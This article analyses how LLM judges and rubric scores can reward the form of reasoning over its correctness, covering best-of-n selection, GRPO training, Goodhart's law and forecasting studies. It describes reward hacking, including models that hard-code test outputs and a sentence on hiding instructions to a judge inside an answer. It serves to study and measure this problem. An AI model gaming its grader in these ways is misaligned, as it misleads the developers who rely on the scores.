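# When an LLM Judge Rewards the Form of Reasoning Rather Than Its Correctness

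## What LLM judges, rubrics and Goodhart's law are

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, compares or accepts the output of other models. Papers also call it a verifier, a grader or a generative reward model. Developers use its scores to rank models, pick the best of several answers and train new models. A judge can give an answer credit for its appearance, such as orderly steps, headings, a full explanation or a few sensible caveats, even when the conclusion is wrong. If developers select or train models on such a judge's scores, the scores may rise while the answers become no more accurate, or even less so. Neat reasoning and true conclusions do often go together, so the size of the problem has to be measured.

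### Why models grade other models

A simple program can grade some tasks, for example by comparing the final number in a mathematics answer with the known result or by running submitted code against tests. Training a model on such grades is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Many other tasks can't be checked this way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) gives the examples of medicine, science and instruction following, where the quality of an open-ended answer depends on its factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning.

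Human experts can judge these things, but slowly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20 graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers from models of differing strength, and 10.4 minutes when both answers came from the same model. Training requires many more judgments. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers to each prompt in a set of 20,000 medical prompts. One pass through the set produces 320,000 answers, which would take a person more than 26,000 hours to grade at five minutes each. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to grade them instead. Human graders also often disagree with each other. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates of only 66% and 63% in two older sets of human judgments.

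### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge write an analysis and then rate the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100, lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and allows no output except the number. Neither prompt gives accuracy priority over the other criteria, so a judge that adds points for good organisation is following its instructions in that respect.

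In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Feng and colleagues record the result as 1, −1 or 0. They give the judge every pair twice, swapping the order the second time, because some judges' verdicts depend on the order.

The third format gives the judge a reference answer, and the judge rates the response against it. This helps with factual questions on which the judge's knowledge may be unreliable. In one training set-up in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), the judge reads the prompt, the response and the reference and gives a score from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. This format requires a reference answer to be available, and for many open-ended questions no single reference covers every good response.

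According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences, while pointwise scoring matters when the score must be meaningful on its own, as in rubric-based grading or feedback to students. Judging formats can also be combined. In *RealMath-Eval*, the judge scores a single student's solution using both a rubric and a reference answer.

### Rubrics and the weighted sum

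A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria that the judge checks one by one. The idea comes from educational measurement, where teachers wanted different markers to grade the same essay in the same way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgment. An analytic rubric gives separate scores for separate qualities, such as accuracy and style. An atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes-or-no statements, so the judge decides only whether an answer does something. According to the paper, developers used rubrics mainly to evaluate models up to 2023 and have increasingly used them as training signals since then.

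Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe a common procedure. The judge receives the question, the answer and a single criterion, writes a short critique, and ends with "true" or "false". A program repeats this for each criterion and adds up the results. If criterion *k* has weight *w<sub>k</sub>*, and *v<sub>k</sub>* is 1 when the judge finds the criterion satisfied and 0 when it does not, the score is

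$$\text{score} = \frac{w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_K v_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}$$

If the weights are positive, the result is always between 0 and 1. Some papers, including *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), use weights that add up to 1, so they omit the division.

In an invented example, two models are asked how much of a 500 mg dose of a drug remains after 18 hours if its half-life is 6 hours. Eighteen hours is three half-lives, so the amount falls from 500 to 250 to 125 to 62.5 mg. One model answers only "62.5 mg". The other writes half a page with headings, defines a half-life, halves the dose step by step, and adds that patients clear drugs at different rates, but it counts only two half-lives in 18 hours and concludes that 125 mg remains. The weights below are those Gunjal and colleagues used for "essential" (1.0) and "important" (0.7) criteria.

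| Criterion | Weight | Terse answer, 62.5 mg | Long answer, 125 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that 62.5 mg remains | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains half-life and shows the halving | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Notes that clearance differs between patients | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Score | | 1.0 / 2.4 = 0.42 | 1.4 / 2.4 = 0.58 |

The wrong answer wins even though every verdict in the table is right. Gunjal and colleagues hold that factual correctness must outweigh stylistic clarity. Here the correct figure outweighs each of the other two criteria, but not both together. Their rubrics have 7 to 20 items per prompt, which leaves plenty of room for lesser items to add up. The result also depends on how the criteria are labelled. If the note about clearance were "optional", which has a weight of 0.3 in their scheme, the two answers would tie at 0.50. If both lesser criteria were optional, the right answer would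 win by 0.63 to 0.38. A judge that missed the miscount and accepted the first criterion too would give the long answer a perfect 1.0.

The example separates correctness from form. A response is correct if its conclusion is true, or is the one that the evidence supports. Form is everything that can change while the conclusion stays the same, including layout, length, stock phrases, caveats, and the presence and fluency of an explanation. Form can be useful, and a nurse reading the answer might well want the explanation. The harm comes from treating the total score as a measure of correctness.

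The first criterion and the last two in the table are presence-based, so an answer satisfies them by including something, which for the first is the right conclusion. An absence-based criterion rewards avoiding something, such as a false claim or irrelevant material. Papers score faults differently. Gunjal and colleagues word these criteria positively ("the response avoids misinformation") and give them a weight of 0.9. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula allows negative weights and awards the size of the weight when the fault is absent, so even an empty answer would earn those points. Zhang and colleagues' formula subtracts points for a fault and gives none for avoiding it.

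Some developers skip the sum and have the judge read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. Developers who do this don't have to tune weights by hand, but nobody can say exactly how much the correct figure counted relative to the caveat.

### Selection and training

A score that nobody acts on changes nothing. It exerts pressure once somebody uses it to decide which outputs, or which models, survive.

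The simplest way is selection. In best-of-*n* selection, a program samples *n* answers to a question from an unchanged model, the judge scores each, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Developers also use selection when they try ten wordings of an instruction and keep the top scorer, or save copies of a model during training (checkpoints) and release the one the judge rates best. Leaderboards that rank models by a judge's verdicts select among whole models, and *Not All Criteria Matter* mentions the use of rubric scores to choose which answers go into a training set. All of these methods also select for whatever the judge over-credits.

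Reinforcement learning goes further, because it changes the model. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is its reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and the judge or another grader scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the policy to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

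*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers per question, Gunjal and colleagues used 16, and Zhang and colleagues used 8. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) describes group-based methods, represented by GRPO, as the dominant approach in RLVR. DeepSeek also used GRPO for R1, its 2025 reasoning model, which a researcher called "quite influential" in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). GRPO compares each answer's score only with the group average, not with an outside standard. If the two half-life answers made up a group, the wrong one would score above the average and the right one below it, and the update would push the policy towards the wrong one.

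Experimenters therefore often use two separate judges. The training judge supplies the reward, while a reference judge, which is stronger or at least independent, scores the same answers but plays no part in training. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three leading models from different companies as the reference judge, and they caution that the panel is a stronger reference but not ground truth.

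### Goodhart's law

The general problem with acting on a score is called Goodhart's law, a name that comes from central banking. Around 1970 the Bank of England asked Charles Goodhart, then one of its economists, to find out whether the demand for money in Britain followed incomes and interest rates predictably. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used the finding as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the breakdown to the change in policy itself. Banks now competed for deposits by offering much better interest rates, and the broad measure of money, which included those deposits, grew far faster than incomes could explain. A narrower measure went on behaving as before. Similar relationships failed in most developed countries in those years,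 and the worst failure was almost always in the central bank's preferred measure.

Goodhart turned this into what the memoir calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that whenever a government relies on an observed statistical regularity for purposes of control, "that regularity will collapse". People now usually quote a version from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

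Taken literally, both versions are too strong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a more gradual change: high reward indicates real quality early in training but becomes a less reliable sign of it as the policy moves towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Manheim and Garrabrant, cited in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), also divide the law into four mechanisms: regressional (the top score is partly due to error), extremal (the relationship fails at unusual values), causal (raising the measure does not advance the goal) and adversarial (someone deliberately exploits the gap between the measure and the goal).

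For LLM judges, the measure is the proxy score, meaning the score that developers select or train on, as distinct from the quality it stands for. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score while the intended quality stays flat or falls. According to Wang and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues use a stricter definition that counts only cases where the true quality falls. Reward hacking is older than LLM judges. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a program in a racing game that spun in circles collecting points and never finished the race, and language models that passed software tests by writing the expected outputs directly into the code. Reward hacking doesn't require a plan, because an optimiser that favours higher scores will end up with the same behaviour without one.

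Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to compressing many qualities into a single number. Very different answers can then share a score, and a flawed evaluator may rate a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same. For example, a policy that gets the half-life question wrong in one line scores 0 on the rubric above, but it can reach 0.58 by adding an explanation and a caveat without correcting the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues expect optimisation to favour surface features of this kind because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

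## How selecting on a judge's score magnifies a preference for form

A judge that gives slightly too much credit for form does limited damage when it grades a single answer. The damage grows when a program keeps the highest-scoring of many answers, because that answer is likely to be strong on everything the judge rewards, including things it should have ignored. In a small statistical model of this effect, a preference for form usually slows the gain in accuracy from selection, and turns it into a loss only under a fairly strict condition.

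### What the winner looks like

Suppose that the judge scores each answer to a question as

$$S = C + bF + \text{noise}$$

Here *C* is correctness and *F* is form, both in standard deviations from the average candidate, so each has mean 0 and variance 1. The number *b* is the weight of form relative to correctness, and *r* is the correlation between the two. The noise is random error with variance *σ*², unrelated to either. All three follow a normal (Gaussian) curve. The standard deviation of the score is then

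$$\text{sd}(S) = \sqrt{1 + b^2 + 2br + \sigma^2}$$

Two steps give the expected correctness of the winner. For normal variables, the expected correctness of an answer with score *s* is *s* times the covariance of *C* and *S*, divided by the variance of *S*. That covariance is 1 + *br*, and the matching figure for form is *b* + *r*. The expected top score among *n* answers is *m*(*n*) × sd(*S*), where *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal curve. Multiplying the two gives the expected change from picking an answer at random:

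$$\text{change in } C = \frac{m(n)\,(1 + br)}{\text{sd}(S)} \qquad \text{change in } F = \frac{m(n)\,(b + r)}{\text{sd}(S)}$$

In *Sampling with Costs*, Skufca and ben-Avraham (2015) derived the version without a form term, using the example of a committee that interviews *n* job candidates and hires the most impressive one. The function *m*(*n*) grows slowly, from 0.56 for two candidates to 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 1.766 for sixteen and 2.38 for seventy.

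The table gives the expected changes at *n* = 16 for five invented judges.

| Judge | *b* | *r* | Noise variance | Change in score | Change in correctness | Change in form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Noisy, indifferent to form | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Noisy, likes form, form unrelated to correctness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.06 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Noisy, likes form a little, form goes with correctness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.93 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
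| Loves form, form goes with error | 2 | −0.6 | 0 | 2.85 | −0.22 | 1.53 |

The third judge weights form as heavily as correctness, and its picks are still much better than random ones. But an equally noisy judge that ignored form would have raised correctness by 1.25 instead of 1.02, and the third judge's score rises three times as much as correctness does. With the last judge, correctness falls while the score rises almost as much as it did with the third. Anyone who looked only at the scores would think both judges were working well.

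The sign of the change in correctness depends only on 1 + *br*. Accuracy falls when *br* < −1 and rises when *br* > −1, though by less than the score suggests. Noise shrinks the gain, but neither noise nor a larger *n* can reverse it. If form and correctness are uncorrelated or positively correlated, the winner is on average no less correct than a random pick, however heavily the judge weights form. At *r* = −0.6, selection lowers correctness only if the judge weights form more than 1.67 times as heavily as correctness. A negative correlation could arise under a strict word limit, for instance, if headings and caveats take up space that the model would otherwise use to check its working.

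The fourth judge shows that a preference for form can even help. When well-presented answers are more often right, form gives a noisy judge a second signal of correctness, and it picks better answers than the judge that ignores form (1.33 against 1.25). The effect of this preference therefore depends heavily on how closely the quality of reasoning tracks accuracy in real models.

The formula also makes a prediction that published figures can test. The quantity (1 + *br*)/sd(*S*) is the correlation between score and correctness among answers to the same question, so a judge should capture that fraction of the gain a perfect judge would achieve. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports both numbers for five judges, each choosing among four answers to about 500 prompts:

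| Judge | Correlation within a prompt | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 19% |

The match is close, but five judges are a small sample and the reference labels are only a stand-in for quality. For every judge, the correlation across all prompts was higher than the correlation within a prompt (0.59 for Claude Sonnet 4, for example). The correlation across all prompts rises when a judge gives higher scores on prompts that draw better answers, but this doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt.

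### When most candidates are wrong

The model treats correctness as a matter of degree, but many answers are either right or wrong, and many judges only accept or reject them. Then the difficulty of the question matters as much as the judge's preference for form.

Suppose 5% of candidate answers to a hard question are correct, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers, 10% of plain wrong answers and 30% of polished wrong answers. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are right, and the judge accepts 47.5 of them on average. If the 950 wrong answers are all plain, it accepts 95 of them, so 33% of accepted answers are right. If they are all polished, it accepts 285, and only 14% of accepted answers are right. The overall acceptance rate rises from 14% to 33%, which looks like progress to anyone who tracks only that rate. If half of the wrong answers are polished, three-quarters of the wrong answers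 the judge accepts are polished.

Even at 14%, the judge nearly triples the user's chance of a right answer. Filtering would hurt only if the judge accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which is the accept-or-reject version of *br* < −1. On an easy question, where 90% of candidates are correct, polish hardly matters. Accepted answers are right 99% of the time if the wrong candidates are plain and 97% of the time if they are polished.

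Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the same arithmetic as a formula. If a fraction *a* of answers is correct, then

$$\text{pass rate} = a \times \text{TPR} + (1 - a) \times \text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and FPR is the false-positive rate. The pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most 1 − *a*, so the judge has the most room to mislead where the model is weakest.

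Zhou also ran best-of-*n* with LLM judges. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then judged them without running them or seeing the unit tests used to determine which were correct. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. When the judge picked the best of 16, the gap grew to 0.588, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. Qwen3-8B, a larger judge from the same family, still had a gap of 0.378 on the same programs.

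These figures are limited evidence about form. Zhou measured everything that makes a judge accept a wrong program, and presentation is only part of that. For some problems all 16 programs may have been wrong, so no judge could have picked a correct one. The gap also depended heavily on the judge's instructions. With the same programs, Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of −0.106 under a strict prompt, meaning that it rejected too much, and +0.722 under a lenient one.

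### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The *S* = *C* + *bF* model covers only part of what can go wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, and each has a counterpart in LLM judging.

The third judge in the first table shows regressional Goodhart, because its winner scores highest partly through correctness, partly through presentation and partly through luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable, because no real measure is exact. It occurs even when the score doesn't reward form. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compared eight ways of running one language model on multiple-choice questions, with each answer checked automatically. When each configuration answered its own 8 questions, the winner's score overstated the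 best configuration's true accuracy by 19 percentage points on average. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, it overstated it by 3 points.

Regressional error is at least predictable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, since one can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. For the third judge, this means dividing the rise in score by three.

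Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches unusual answers for which the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in a judge's training data, the judge may keep rewarding length long after extra words stop helping. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. A developer can estimate regressional error from ordinary answers but can learn little from them about how the judge will treat a 5,000-word answer.

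Causal Goodhart requires an intervention as well as selection. Suppose careful solvers tend both to get the right answer and to list their assumptions. A judge that rewards listed assumptions will then pick out careful work. If a developer adds "list your assumptions" to the model's instructions, every answer will have the list, careful or not, and the judge can no longer use it to identify careful work. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this with a teacher who changes the grades instead of teaching the pupils. Rewriting the prompt or training the model can cause this problem, but plain best-of-*n* can't, because it only chooses among answers the model would have written anyway.

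Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with a different aim exploits the measure. A company entering a leaderboard might learn that the judge likes confident summaries and tune its model to write them, or hide an instruction to the judge inside an answer. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" here, named after a story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones, though they treat the story with some doubt. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments because their models were too weak, and they warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

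### The point past which more selection hurts

In the normal-curve model, correctness changes in proportion to *m*(*n*), so it either rises with every extra candidate or falls from the start. The model therefore can't produce the rise and later fall that Gao and colleagues found in the best-known early experiments on the subject.

They worked with reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to give each answer a single number. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. When they then optimised against a proxy, the large model's score, which they called the gold score, rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score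 kept rising.

To measure the amount of optimisation they used *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

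The constant *α* sets the early gain and *β* sets how strongly that gain is reduced as *d* grows. Both differ between the two methods. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because *d* grows slowly with *n*, the decline takes many samples. If the gain peaked at 16 samples, it would reach zero only at about 4,200. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so their gains declined later. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

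The early part of the curve agrees with the *S* = *C* + *bF* model. For large *n*, *m*(*n*) grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln *n* and the divergence roughly as ln *n*, so the model's gain is proportional to *d*, like the *α* term. Gao and colleagues link *α* to regressional Goodhart and attribute the *β* term mostly to extremal Goodhart.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the normal curve more support. The paper repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human and studied how the gain depends on the amount of training data. It found that the gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons, whichever is smaller. Optimising harder than the data can support therefore brings no further gain and risks a loss. The paper compares the process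 to picking among independent normal draws with the help of noisy comparisons.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work out when the true reward peaks under best-of-*n*. "Inference-time" means that the policy stays fixed and only the selection gets stricter. They define the hacking threshold as the amount of selection beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy score keeps rising. They prove that, for any bounded true reward, the curve of true reward against selection has at most one turning point.

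A made-up example shows how answer quality can peak and then fall as the judge chooses from more candidates. Rank all possible answers by the judge's score, and suppose that an answer's true quality equals its rank, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, except that the top 5% look impressive but have a quality of zero. A random answer has an expected quality of 0.45. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4 candidates raises this to 0.62, the peak. With 16 candidates, the chosen answer is more likely than not to come from the worthless top 5%, and expected quality drops to 0.39, below that of a random answer. With 50 candidates, it is 0.07. This judge is right about 95% of answers and would do well in most tests of agreement.

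The effect of increasing *n* in best-of-*n* selection depends on how true quality changes with the judge's score at each end of the ranking. If quality rises with the score among the lowest-ranked answers but falls among the highest-ranked, selection helps up to a threshold and then hurts. If quality rises at both ends, more selection keeps helping, and if it falls at both ends, selection hurts from the start. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, the quality of the selected answer dips before it improves. Khalaf and colleagues head the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it doesn't make a peak certain. In their experiments with small reward models trained on imperfect labels, true reward peaked and then declined in some runs. In others, the proxy's scores conflicted with the true reward throughout, and the best policy was not to select at all.

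To find the threshold, a developer needs true scores for at least a sample of answers. A developer can also choose among candidates at random, giving higher scorers better odds, so that one inflated score doesn't decide the outcome. Khalaf and colleagues gained about 10% over ordinary best-of-*n* this way once *n* reached about 50, in a simulation where the proxy misjudged only the top 5% of answers. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only a modest benefit, because no single setting worked best for both safety and task success.

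Selecting on a judge's score can still improve answers, as Zhang and colleagues found when they used rubric judges for best-of-*n* selection on open-ended medical and scientific questions. The measured gain depends on the final grader, because a grader that shares the judge's preference for form will count extra form as extra quality.

### Where the normal curve fails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal curve, but they may be more common in judges' scores. Rare, large errors matter most in best-of-*n*, which picks the highest-scoring answer. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that earns an enormous bonus from the judge, whether or not the answer is right. With 16 candidates, the phrase turns up less than 2% of the time. With 1,000 candidates it turns up 63% of the time, and with 5,000 nearly always. The winner is then almost always an answer with the phrase,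 which is no more likely to be correct than a random answer, so the benefit of selection at *n* = 16 is lost.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call this outcome, where pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, the weak form of the law. In the strong form, pushing further harms the goal, as it would here if the phrase were more common in wrong answers. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to cases where the goal and the gap are not independent. Form that trades off against correctness is one such case.

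The model also requires the candidates to keep coming from the same source. In best-of-*n* they do, so *r* and the share of polished wrong answers stay fixed however many samples the program draws. Training changes the source, and each round of selection starts from the results of the last, so a kind of answer that was initially one in 1,000 can become the most common. When Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts about school mathematics, accuracy stayed at about 20%, but the original judge's false-positive rate on the model's wrong answers rose from 0.65 to 0.91. In the hard-question example, the equivalent would be a rise in the 30% acceptance rate for polished errors during training. The wrong answers that got through were also shorter on average after training than before, so length can't explain the change.

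## How well the quality of reasoning predicts a correct answer

A developer who rewards good reasoning assumes that well-reasoned answers are more often correct. Published correlations between reasoning quality and correctness for individual answers range from near zero to about 0.6. They are highest in mathematics, where the grader can compare each step with a known solution, and much lower in forecasting, where the grader has none.

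### Written reasons in forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people give the probability that an event will happen, often with a few sentences of explanation, and the outcome later shows how good the probability was. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 55,463 of these explanations, or rationales, from a tournament on world affairs that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Half of the rationales were 35 words or shorter.

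The researchers described 60 patterns of reasoning, drawn mostly from research on judgment. They expected some, such as working from how often similar events have happened, to predict accuracy, and others, such as reducing a complicated situation to a single cause, to predict error. GPT-4o read each forecast with its rationale and scored every pattern 0, 1 or 2. The researchers then combined the scores into one number, using regression weights fitted to the accuracy of other forecasts.

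The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. For single forecasts, they compared this score with that of the median of up to 11 preceding forecasts. For each forecaster, they averaged standardised scores over a season. The table gives the correlations with accuracy, including those from a separate forecasting experiment in 2025.

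| Data | What predicts accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tournament | Composite of reasoning patterns | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| | Older text-analysis methods | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| | Length (square root of word count) | about 0 | 0.24 |
| Rationales that other forecasters rated | Composite | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| | Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 2025 experiment | Composite, with tournament weights | 0.16 | 0.46 |
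| | Human ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The figures for single forecasts are low partly because one outcome is a noisy test. If an event has a true chance of 10%, a forecaster who says 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.09, and one who says 30% has an expected score of 0.13. But one time in ten the event happens, and then the worse forecaster gets the better score, 0.49 against 0.81. Averaging over many questions removes much of this luck. When Karvetski and colleagues fitted the composite on one season and tested it on the next, it predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better (0.16) than the forecaster's past record did (0.13).

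Luck may not explain the whole difference between the columns. Longer rationales did not come with better individual forecasts, yet people who wrote at length were somewhat better forecasters over a season. They may have taken more care in general, and the seasonal measure also rewards people who keep updating their forecasts. Length would then help predict how good an author is overall, but not whether a particular answer is right. That could help someone choose among models, but not among candidates in best-of-*n* selection, which all come from the same model.

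The human raters were forecasters in the tournament and used a checklist of good practice. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the length of the rationale, although length was useless for predicting the accuracy of a single forecast. They also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the strongest predictor of low accuracy in a regression. The comparison with GPT-4o is somewhat unfair, because GPT-4o saw the probability and the raters saw only the rationale. In the 2025 experiment, human ratings did slightly better than the composite on single forecasts. That experiment also counters the concern that GPT-4o remembered the outcomes, since its training data ended well before the questions were settled.

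Most rubric judges, like the human raters, use weights that come from somebody's idea of good reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues instead fitted their weights to thousands of known outcomes, so an ordinary rubric may do worse than 0.19 on the same task.

The composite was also much better at identifying bad forecasts than the best ones. When the researchers sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score, accuracy relative to the crowd improved by 0.09 from the lowest group to the third-lowest. It improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three.

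This helps explain why selecting forecasts by their rationales achieved little. Karvetski and colleagues took the first 30 forecasts on each question and combined only the 10 or 20 with the highest-scoring rationales. The result was hardly better than combining all 30, especially when they used the median, which already limits the influence of the outliers that the filter tends to remove. Ranking people by their reasoning over the whole season did help, as did ranking them by past accuracy.

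Under the normal-curve formula, a judge with a correlation of 0.19 captures 19% of the possible gain from selection. But the formula assumes that a score is equally informative at every level. Best-of-*n* picks from the top of the ranking, where these scores were least informative, so the real share could be smaller.

### When language models write the reasons

When language models are compared with one another, the quality of their reasoning correlates strongly with the accuracy of their answers. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives every model the same news and market prices and asks for probabilities on live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. On a sample of 100 events, Claude Sonnet 4 rated each model's reasoning from 1 to 5 on how well the model chose sources, extracted evidence, synthesized it, turned its reasoning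 into a probability, and handled uncertainty. The Brier scores below come from the full set of 1,367 events.

| Model | Average reasoning score | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

Yang and colleagues don't report a correlation between reasoning quality and error, but their published averages for eleven models and variants give one of −0.87, meaning that better reasoning went with lower error. Much of this correlation comes from the three weakest models. Without them it is −0.61, and the Brier scores of the remaining eight are so close that their margins of error mostly overlap.

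These correlations, too, compare models rather than individual forecasts. GPT-5 both argues and forecasts better than Llama 4 Scout, but the better argued of two GPT-5 forecasts isn't necessarily the more accurate one. The human check on the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, doesn't settle this, because it measured agreement about the reasoning, not about the forecasts. People who rated 170 of the rationales came within one point of the judge's scores at least 94% of the time, but one point is a wide margin when the models' averages all lie between 2.7 and 3.9.

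Asking for fuller reasoning did not improve the forecasts. Yang and colleagues tried a prompt that gave the judge more to read by making the models set out their reasoning under the headings it would grade. Brier scores got slightly better for six models and slightly worse for six others, and they call the differences insignificant.

### Plausible science and actual results

A model can also be good at recognising a sound approach and poor at predicting what will happen. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions built from 4,760 scientific results that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. Six models were tested on results that came out after each model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 did best at choosing which of four technical approaches would produce an advance. It was right 79% of the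 time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions about whether a specific result would appear by a given date, it scored 49%, and none of the six models scored above 53%.

In one example, the question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that certain drugs could strengthen pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without further effects on breathing or the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, arguing that such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by then. Starting from a base rate is good forecasting practice, and many graders would give it credit, but the finding did appear.

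GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% on yes-or-no questions about results published before its training data ended, so the questions may depend on details that models don't retain, and the low scores may have less to do with foresight. But the questions were not impossible, since people who saw the same evidence as GPT-4o in a test on 100 AI-related results got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, while GPT-4o got 52.5%.

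Wu and colleagues also asked the models to propose their own methods. GPT-5.4-mini graded each proposal from 0 to 10 on alignment, specificity, novelty and feasibility, and the overall score was the unweighted average of the four. The overall score rose from 3.26 for GPT-4o to 5.04 for GPT-5.4. Specificity rose by 3.3 points and novelty by 2.5, which together account for about four-fifths of the increase. Alignment rose by only 1.1, to 3.3.

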